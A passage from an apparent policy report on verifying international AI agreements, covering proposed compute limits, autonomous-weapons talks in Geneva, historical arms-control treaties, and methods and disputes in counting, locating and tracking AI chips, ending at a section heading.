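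A low limit covers more of the training that might be dangerous. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, so a ban at 10^24 FLOP leaves a margin for error that a ban at 10^27 would not. The margin also affects how to apply Nitze's standard. A run just above 10^24 would break the treaty but, on the drafters' own view of 2025 methods, would be unlikely to produce a dangerous model, so inspectors could catch it late without disaster, whereas one just above 10^27 might already have produced the system the treaty was meant to prevent. A higher limit would probably be easier to get through the Senate, since it would be easier to check and would cost American companies less, but it would offer less protection.

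### Three objections and the replies

Software progress would make any fixed compute limit less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a little over four years from now, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22, and 16 H100s could train it in a week. A single advance can also bring a large drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. The technical body could lower the limits as methods improved, but each reduction would make hidden sites harder to find.

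The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. They concede that developing a different kind of AI might take only a few people and ordinary computers. This is a serious weakness in their case, because the chip limits work only as long as the research ban holds, and research is harder to verify than chips. A research ban would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States, where courts have never settled whether the government can treat privately produced nuclear research as secret from the moment it is created.

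A country that leads in AI may also see no reason to stop. The drafters list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan, but they argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify giving up the lead. This argument could persuade a government that believes the estimate, but not one that shares Sacks's view that such fears are a panic. Scher and Thiergart also accept that the United States might not need an agreement, at least in the short term, if export controls and very strong security for its models preserved its lead.

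The treaty's drafters say that the political will for it does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that this is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't", and suggests that a crisis or near miss could change minds. In the meantime, the United States and China could move in stages, first making joint promises and tracking their own chips, then warning each other of major training runs, and then testing inspection methods before accepting limits. The incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 resembles an early stage of this process.

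Waiting for a crisis would make verification harder, because in the meantime chips spread, software improves and governments find reasons to build secret data centres. The draft concentrates on training partly because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence. Once models can, inspectors will also have to check what finished models are doing, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder and perhaps impossible. They therefore want governments to start locating chips and testing inspection methods now, and neither country needs a treaty to do so.

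## The case for agreeing on rules before they can be verified

Reliable ways to check AI may take years to develop, and some advocates want rules in the meantime. Campaigners against autonomous weapon systems are asking for a binding treaty now because they expect limits to become harder to agree on once armies depend on the weapons. Others doubt that the great powers will accept limits soon and recommend voluntary confidence-building measures instead.

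### Binding law without inspectors

Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots jointly called for negotiations, with a fixed deadline, on a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention, adopted in 1980, bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Each of its protocols covers a different kind of weapon and binds only the states that join it. The three organisations warned that autonomous weapons were reportedly already being tested and deployed, and could become entrenched in military practice before any law restricted them. Stop Killer Robots also argues that the weapons are cheap enough to multiply quickly, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

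The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) starts from the existing laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explained that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC would therefore ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects the user cannot adequately predict or control, and restrict the rest. A system that only shoots down incoming missiles could probably stay in service under these rules.

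The case for agreeing on rules doesn't depend on knowing what a rival is doing. Every state has joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions, although the conventions have no system for inspecting armies. They rely largely on each state to train its own soldiers and prosecute its own war criminals. A protocol on autonomous weapons could similarly rely on each defence ministry's lawyers to reject forbidden designs before the army buys them.

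Such a protocol would restrain some armies much more than others, a complaint Dodge and Hochberg make about AI treaties in general. Campaigners could answer that a rule protects civilians from the armies that obey it, even if others don't. This answer is less convincing when the forbidden weapon would help win battles, because a government that complied might lose more of its own soldiers.

### What the Geneva conference decided

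In 2023, the convention's parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Under these elements, states should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of operations, and make the weapons possible to deactivate where feasible, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The elements also state that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. But the ICRC pointed out that the experts had agreed on no specific bans and mostly confirmed general principles of existing law. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations'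 *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

On 29 October, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's parties to negotiate an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Voting for a resolution does not commit a country to ratify a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots itself counts only 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

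The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November, a few hours behind schedule. Citing conference documents, 日本時事新聞 reported that delegations had proposed very different mandates for the experts' next period of work.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
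| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

Under the decision, the experts will "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported the conference's president as saying that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". In their 2028 report, the experts must recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", A News reported. But ABC News' *Nations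 at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) noted that any country can block a decision under the convention, so the states that resisted a binding mandate in 2026 could block a binding protocol in 2028.

The United States, Russia and Israel had signalled opposition to binding rules. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak last, and no other state supported it, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief* reported that diplomats had told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while American delegates looked for a text everyone could accept. It also found that press accounts conflict on France's and Germany's positions. The Guardian listed them, with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, but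 NPR counted both among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules.

Washington argued in a working paper of 4 November that governments could update non-binding rules more easily as technology changed and could apply them without waiting for ratification. It said a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it. It also said that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomous functions could reduce the risk to civilians. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that existing law was enough and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions "have matured", according to a French researcher quoted by Excélsior.

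None of these reported reasons concerns verification, so the Geneva outcome is not evidence that fear of secret cheating prevented a treaty. But Russia's position would make later verification harder, because if each state chose its own form of human control, inspectors would have no common standard to check against.

The American point about separate legal regimes matters even if every government tells the truth, because an army bound by a protocol could face an enemy whose government had openly refused to ratify it. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that several European countries recently left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines over the threat from Russia. Russia had never joined the treaty, so these countries had reason to leave without suspecting a hidden violation.

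Campaigners have a way to avoid the consensus rule on opening negotiations. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the UN Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference if a state proposes a protocol in writing under Article 8 of the convention and a majority of the parties (65 or more) agree. The conference would be open to all states, but it could not make the United States or Russia ratify the result.

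### What notification channels can and cannot do

Voluntary measures avoid ratification altogether. Lonergan argued in War on the Rocks in November 2026 that the United States and China are more likely to agree on such measures than on arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and the great powers have shown little interest in new agreements. They are also unsure what military advantages AI will bring, so they are reluctant to give any up. But neither the United States nor China wants to start a war by accident. Lonergan cites a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly caused a war between them in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran.

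Lonergan draws on Cold War experience. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, agreed in 1972 on measures to reduce the risk of crises at sea, and agreed in 1987 to create permanent centres for exchanging messages about nuclear risks. In 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber crises. President Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. Russia received the warning but continued to deny that it had interfered.

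The same limits would apply to the AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September. Suppose a software fault made a Chinese naval drone ram an American ship. Beijing could tell Washington within minutes that nobody had ordered the collision and that it was recalling its other drones. Washington could not check what had gone wrong in the software, but it could see whether the other drones turned back, and that might be enough to prevent retaliation. A government planning a real attack could send the same message to gain time, so the channel helps most when both sides want to avoid a fight.

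Some notifications are easy for the recipient to check. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union notified each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, and each had satellites that could detect the launch. A government would have no similar way to check another government's report that an AI model had failed a safety test. If China reported few AI incidents, American officials could not tell whether few had occurred or China had reported only some of them.

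Lonergan accepts that confidence-building measures are unlikely to deter aggression and that negotiating them can become an end in itself. But they can provide early warning even if governments are dishonest. If two governments have exchanged routine notices for years and one suddenly stops, the other has a reason to look more closely. A record of accurate notices might also reassure some senators before a vote on a later treaty, but it would be little evidence about chips or weapons that the notices did not cover.

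### The Biological Weapons Convention

Past treaties without inspectors offer a test of the campaigners' argument, and the most serious failure among them is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Its parties promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A party that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, and the Senate approved the convention unanimously in 1974.

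The Soviet Union ratified the convention too and then secretly expanded its programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them in a network of supposedly civilian research institutes and factories called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that it had continued after the Soviet Union joined the convention. The convention clearly failed Nitze's standard, because other governments took well over a decade to learn the extent of a militarily significant violation.

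From 1995 governments tried to add the missing verification by negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits to laboratories. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put American biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. The talks collapsed that year. In 2025 another group of states was still looking for ways to strengthen the convention, "including possible legally-binding measures", according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

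If states agree on AI rules first and leave inspections for later, they will have less to gain by accepting inspectors, because they will already enjoy whatever benefits the rules bring. But this sequence has worked at least once. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war without providing for inspections, and the Chemical Weapons Convention added them 68 years later, in 1993. Several states used chemical weapons in the intervening years.

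### The ban on blinding lasers

Another treaty without inspectors has a better record. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. No secret programme close to the Soviet one in scale has been found. People often cite the protocol as a case of states banning a weapon before anyone used it, and 日本時事新聞 reported that 111 states had joined by May 2026.

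Neither treaty has inspectors, so the difference must have other causes. One is probably that biological weapons seemed to have more military value. Soviet leaders thought they could kill on a strategic scale, whereas a laser that blinds one soldier at a time does little that a rifle cannot. The laser protocol also let armies keep the lasers they valued most, such as those that measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes blind people incidentally.

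Secret violations would also be easier to detect with blinding lasers than with biological weapons. Equipment for growing anthrax can also make vaccines, and an outbreak may look natural, which is why the contaminated meat story lasted so long. A state could hide blinding lasers in a warehouse, but they would affect a war only if many soldiers used them, and military doctors would soon notice a pattern of eye injuries. Other states therefore risked little by joining the protocol without inspections.

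Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The laser protocol has no known violations, but nobody inspects for them. Armies might also have abandoned blinding lasers without a ban, in which case the protocol achieved less than its record suggests.

The comparison suggests that the ICRC's two proposed bans have different prospects. A ban on weapons with unpredictable effects would resemble the laser protocol, because commanders already have a reason to avoid weapons that could hit their own troops. Drones that choose human targets are more tempting, because they can keep attacking when jamming cuts the radio link to their operators. They would also be easier to hide, since they need only differ from permitted drones in their software. A limit on compute would be closer still to the biological case, because AI chips are useful to armies and an ordinary commercial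 data centre could hide a forbidden training run.

Weak treaty obligations are easier to ratify because, as with confidence-building measures, little depends on the other side's honesty. If a protocol only repeated the elements the experts agreed on in September, senators could approve it without trusting Russia or China, because American forces would give up almost nothing that the laws of war now allow. Approval could still be slow, as it was for the laser protocol, which President Clinton sent to the Senate in 1997 and senators approved in 2008. A ban on drones that hunt people would protect far more civilians if armies obeyed it. But it would also take a useful weapon away from American soldiers, so senators would have much more reason to ask whether enemy forces would give it up too.

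## Can a state's count of AI chips be checked?

A limit on compute would probably begin with each state declaring how many AI chips it has. Inspectors could check that number against a ledger of chips made, delivered and scrapped. They could also search for undeclared sites. Because the two checks use different evidence, a state hiding chips would have to both falsify sales records and conceal the building that holds the chips.

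### Balancing the ledger

The ledger starts with the chips a state had at the beginning of the year, adds those it made and imported, and subtracts those it exported, scrapped or lost. The result should equal the number of chips it has at the end of the year. If the records add up to 1 million chips and the state declares 800,000, it has to explain the other 200,000.

Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes figures on who owns the world's AI chips. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten used these figures to estimate how many chips could be missing. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips worldwide to the company that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips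 unaccounted for.

The figures given for "chips" appear to be in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Google around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed to comply with American export rules, counts as about 0.15, so ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts some 1.5 million H20s into only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Two governments could therefore honestly report totals for the same warehouse that differ several-fold because they used different units.

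The choice of unit also affects what a cap would limit. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. A cap in H100-equivalents would miss much of the growth in capacity to run agents, because running a finished model also depends on memory and on the links between chips.

The total of 20.2 million seems to describe the end of 2025 and is now well out of date. Epoch has since estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. If the world's stock has grown as fast as sales, it reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September.

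At this scale, even a small percentage error could hide a large programme. An error of 1% in 20.2 million H100-equivalents is 202,000, enough for two clusters of 100,000. Epoch's actual uncertainty is larger. Its estimate for Google's TPU chips ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a gap of 1.4 million, which is more than the total it attributes to China. A treaty count of a single country's chips would be more exact, because the total would be smaller and inspectors could read company accounts. But if China had 2 million H100-equivalents, a 5% error would still be 100,000.

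Some of the error comes from timing. Chip companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, and the chips may not be put to use until weeks or months later. Epoch also leaves out unsold stock, and its figure for China excludes smuggled chips. Inspectors could correct for delays and unsold stock if sellers shared their records. They would also need proof that chips reported as scrapped no longer worked, since an owner could otherwise report working chips as losses.

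Different records can produce quite different totals. Epoch AI's ownership data give China about 5.5% of the world's AI compute (1.12 million out of 20.2 million), while its *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share since 2022 at about 10%, using customs records and estimates of domestic production. The two figures cover different periods, and one counts compute by owner while the other tracks shipments, so they can differ this much even if no one is cheating. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat data on China's AI computing systems as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

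Comparing countries' trade records has nevertheless revealed large gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers this consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips through Malaysia. The gap does not prove smuggling, because countries often record the same trade differently, particularly when goods pass through a third port. Fortune (2025) reported that the US government, already worried about this route, asked Malaysia in March 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips.

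The ledger for Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, also has a gap. According to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A ledger can't show where missing chips are. These 50,000 processors, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents, could be in storage or in China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

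### How small a site inspectors could find

A search for undeclared data centres can begin with overhead images. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and compares images over time to see when builders clear the land and finish the roofs. The sites it has catalogued hold roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, about 15% of its total of 20.2 million. The other 85% is uncatalogued mostly because Epoch set out to list only the largest sites, not because it is hidden. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch also warns that some data centres are too obscure to appear in the news or existing databases, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts (MW) could together hold significant computing power.

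Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a thorough search would find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided nobody was hiding them. A site of that size draws about 10 MW and needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it usually has large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment much like a hospital's or a hotel's. One with 100 fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive features on the outside.

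The 10 MW limit relies heavily on one test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer produced a program that tries to pick out data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. A program that could find half of all such small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in 16, so the test doesn't show that small sites are undetectable. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites were in the sample or how often the program mistook another building for a data centre. They accept that the limit comes from a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

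If a program wrongly flagged 1% of the buildings it examined, a search of a million buildings would produce 10,000 false leads. MIRI's draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections of each party a year, so analysts would have to rule out nearly all of the leads by other means before anyone visited a site.

Electricity records could rule out some candidate sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough to examine one by one, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors would need the host country's help to see utility records and its permission to fly aircraft over a site. Satellites require neither, so they are the main tool when a government refuses to cooperate.

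Deliberate concealment weakens all of these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range they call very uncertain, although a site at the top of it would be difficult to hide. The ledger sets a rough limit, since a hidden site cannot contain more chips than are missing, but a limit of about a million would still allow ten sites of 100,000.

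### Underwater data centres

One proposed hiding place for AI chips is the seabed. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could carry out a training run there on 100,000 H100-equivalents. They found that a well-resourced state could, but that it was unlikely to because hiding them on land would be easier.

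Such a cluster would need 150 to 200 MW. Submarine cables can carry that much power, and seawater would cool the chips. Maintenance is a much greater obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Technicians on land can quickly clean or replace a faulty connection, but operators of existing underwater data centres have to raise the whole capsule to repair anything inside it. Projects so far have also been much smaller. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and a partly submerged site near Shanghai was operating at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

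Teague and colleagues think that other states would have the best chance of detecting an underwater site while its owner was building or repairing it. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that a large cluster would need. Satellites can follow these ships and watch the shipyards that build pressure vessels. Finding a finished site would be much harder. Its heat would rarely show at the surface, and an underwater microphone would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up its hum, which would usually put it inside the host's territorial waters. If a state had laid its cables before the treaty took effect, monitors would have missed the easiest time to find them and would depend on spotting repair visits or on a treaty right to place sensors near the coast.

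### What an undetected site could train

Whether these limits are good enough depends on how much training a site can do before anyone finds it. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of its peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A thousand of them would then take about 29 days to perform 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues estimate 12 days for the same cluster because they assume a speed more than twice as high, which a developer could reach with 8-bit arithmetic.

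| H100s at the site | Approximate power | FLOP in 29 days | Detection if nobody hides the site | Detection if the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10^23 | No distinctive exterior | Very unlikely |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10^24 | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 10^25 | Likely | Uncertain |
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | 10^26 | Very likely | Likely but not certain |

A site too small to find reliably could therefore exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP within a month. A run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would need 100,000 H100s, which inspectors would be much more likely to find. An owner could use fewer chips for longer, but 1,000 H100s would take about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

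### The number of smuggled chips

Three disputes about China show how uncertain a count of AI chips can be. The first is over how many chips were smuggled in. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's total compute.

Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up cases from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that comes from one case, in which American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The indictment states that $510 million worth of servers reached China and alleges more generally that most of the others did too. Epoch then adjusted the total for weak allegations and undiscovered cases, which gave a median of about 530,000.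 For the second method, it multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handled, which gave a median of about 700,000.

Most of the uncertainty in the first estimate comes from the share of smuggling that investigators discover. Epoch assumed this share was between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known 282,000 were 80% of the total, the total would be about 350,000. If they were 10%, it would be about 2.8 million, before any allowance for false allegations.

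Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined. Epoch also used parts of the CNAS model in its black-market estimate. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

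Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. Quartz reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export controls, contradicted him. The guilty plea in the Houston case has since established that at least some diversion took place, though that case involved a few thousand chips at most. Direct records of purchases are sparse. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, searched Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. That is a minimum for one route into China and gives little indication of how many chips arrived by other routes. There is strong evidence of large-scale smuggling, but the plausible totals differ by a factor of more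 than five.

### Huawei's output

The second dispute is about how many AI chips China makes itself. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's. In a September 2026 update, Epoch estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia that year, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if Huawei could not obtain foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is at least as pessimistic. It argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave the company with less than half Nvidia's output.

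SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* supports a higher figure. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to be able to process 60,000 advanced silicon wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It calculated that if all of that capacity went to Huawei's Ascend chips, it could yield tens of millions of dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) a year.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A finished AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory as well as a die, and China makes little of this memory, so dies could pile up unused while Huawei waits for it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia about 99 times Huawei's output, which is the source of the 1% estimate. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times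 its domestic supply of memory, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's own statements do not settle the chip count. One of its executives claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome American restrictions on computing power, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* gives the company's forecast for 2026, but converting revenue into a count requires knowing the price and type of each chip. One large Huawei data centre, in Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. This fits the lower estimates but doesn't show how many chips Huawei has sold elsewhere.

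The memory argument makes the lower estimates more convincing for now, but it depends on how quickly Chinese memory production grows and how much foreign memory Huawei has stockpiled, and outsiders cannot observe either well. Even a small share of Nvidia's output could matter to a treaty. For every 10 million H100-equivalents, 4% is 400,000, enough for four clusters of 100,000.

### DeepSeek's training hardware

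The third dispute concerns which chips the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its models. In its technical report on V3, a model released in December 2024, DeepSeek said it had used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for export to China, for about 2.8 million chip-hours. Outsiders can check whether this is plausible. A common estimate of training compute is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Over 2.8 million chip-hours, each chip would have averaged about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a normal rate for an H800.

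DeepSeek's claim about that run is therefore credible. But the arithmetic shows only that the declared chips could have done the work, not how many others DeepSeek owned or how many it used for earlier experiments. A state's declaration would have the same weakness.

The evidence about V4 is more contested. When DeepSeek released a preview in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that some of the training had run on Ascend chips. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, notes that "training" covers several stages. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, takes far more computing than the fine-tuning that follows, and Huawei did not specify which stage used its chips. However, The Information had reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model with smuggled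 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Nvidia replied that it had seen nothing to substantiate this.

Earlier practice makes it less likely that DeepSeek trained V4 entirely on Ascend chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the working paper behind the CNAS estimate, found that of the models it examined that were developed exclusively in China, only two were trained with Chinese chips. That count stops well before V4, and the hardware has improved since. DeepSeek could also have used both kinds of chip at different stages, in which case both reports would be accurate. Which chips it used affects the other two disputes, because pre-training V4 on Ascend chips would suggest that Huawei can supply large, reliable clusters, while pre-training it on Blackwell chips would suggest that smugglers can.

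### Registering new chips at the factory

Counting future chips would be much easier than finding old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored site. They consider this sufficient today because so few companies are involved. TSMC makes most of the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory for the leading chips. As a last resort, governments could halt production at any factory that refused inspectors.

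If the world's stock of AI computing power keeps doubling every nine months, a registry of new chips would cover half of it after nine months and three-quarters after 18 months. But the number of older, unregistered chips would fall only as they wore out or inspectors found them, and better software would let their owners do more with those that remained.

The output of China's own factories is the hardest part of the count to check. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out sovereignty and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Inspectors inside SMIC's plants could count the wafers going in, but they would also need to know the yield, which is the share of dies that work. If a plant made 100,000 dies a month and reported a yield of 40% when the true figure was 45%, it would have 5,000 undeclared working dies each month, or 60,000 a year.

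Counting several components would make such errors easier to notice. Epoch AI already does this from outside, by calculating how much memory, packaging and silicon its chip sales figures imply and comparing this with estimates of supply (*AI chip components documentation*). Inspectors who saw more memory entering a plant than the declared chips required would have reason to ask questions. Secret factories are a smaller worry at present. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a factory able to make the most advanced chips would be too large and complex to build secretly, and that even a simpler one would be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

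### Checking where chips are

Location verification tests whether a chip is at its registered location. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a chip responds to timed signals from distant servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's response within 10 milliseconds of sending a signal, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server and cannot be in mainland China. A slow response proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

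This method would help most with cases like Megaspeed's. If the 50,000 missing processors responded from Malaysia, the company could clear itself without an inspector counting racks. If they stopped responding, investigators would know which serial numbers to ask about, though an unresponsive chip might be broken or in storage. The method cannot locate chips that lack the feature, which include most existing chips and would include Chinese-made chips unless Beijing agreed to add it.

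Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location. A mandatory version would meet political resistance. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any "backdoors". Under a treaty, both governments would probably have to examine the design before either trusted it.

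American law does not appear to require location verification yet. As introduced in both chambers of Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to verify their location within 180 days of the law taking effect, and to report credible evidence of diversion to the Commerce Department. Congress does not seem to have passed it, and a congressional committee was still recommending it in 2026, along with the Remote Access Security Act, which deals with rented computing power. The Chip Security Act as introduced would make future American exports easier to trace, but it would not cover Huawei's chips or the Nvidia chips already smuggled into China.

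## Can the use of declared chips be checked without exposing secrets?

A government that knows where a rival's chips are still needs evidence from inside the data centre to learn what they are doing, and the rival may not want to provide it. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is optimistic that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to reveal secrets. Research on arms control gives reasons for doubt, because evidence of compliance has often also been useful to an enemy.

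### Why honest states refuse inspectors

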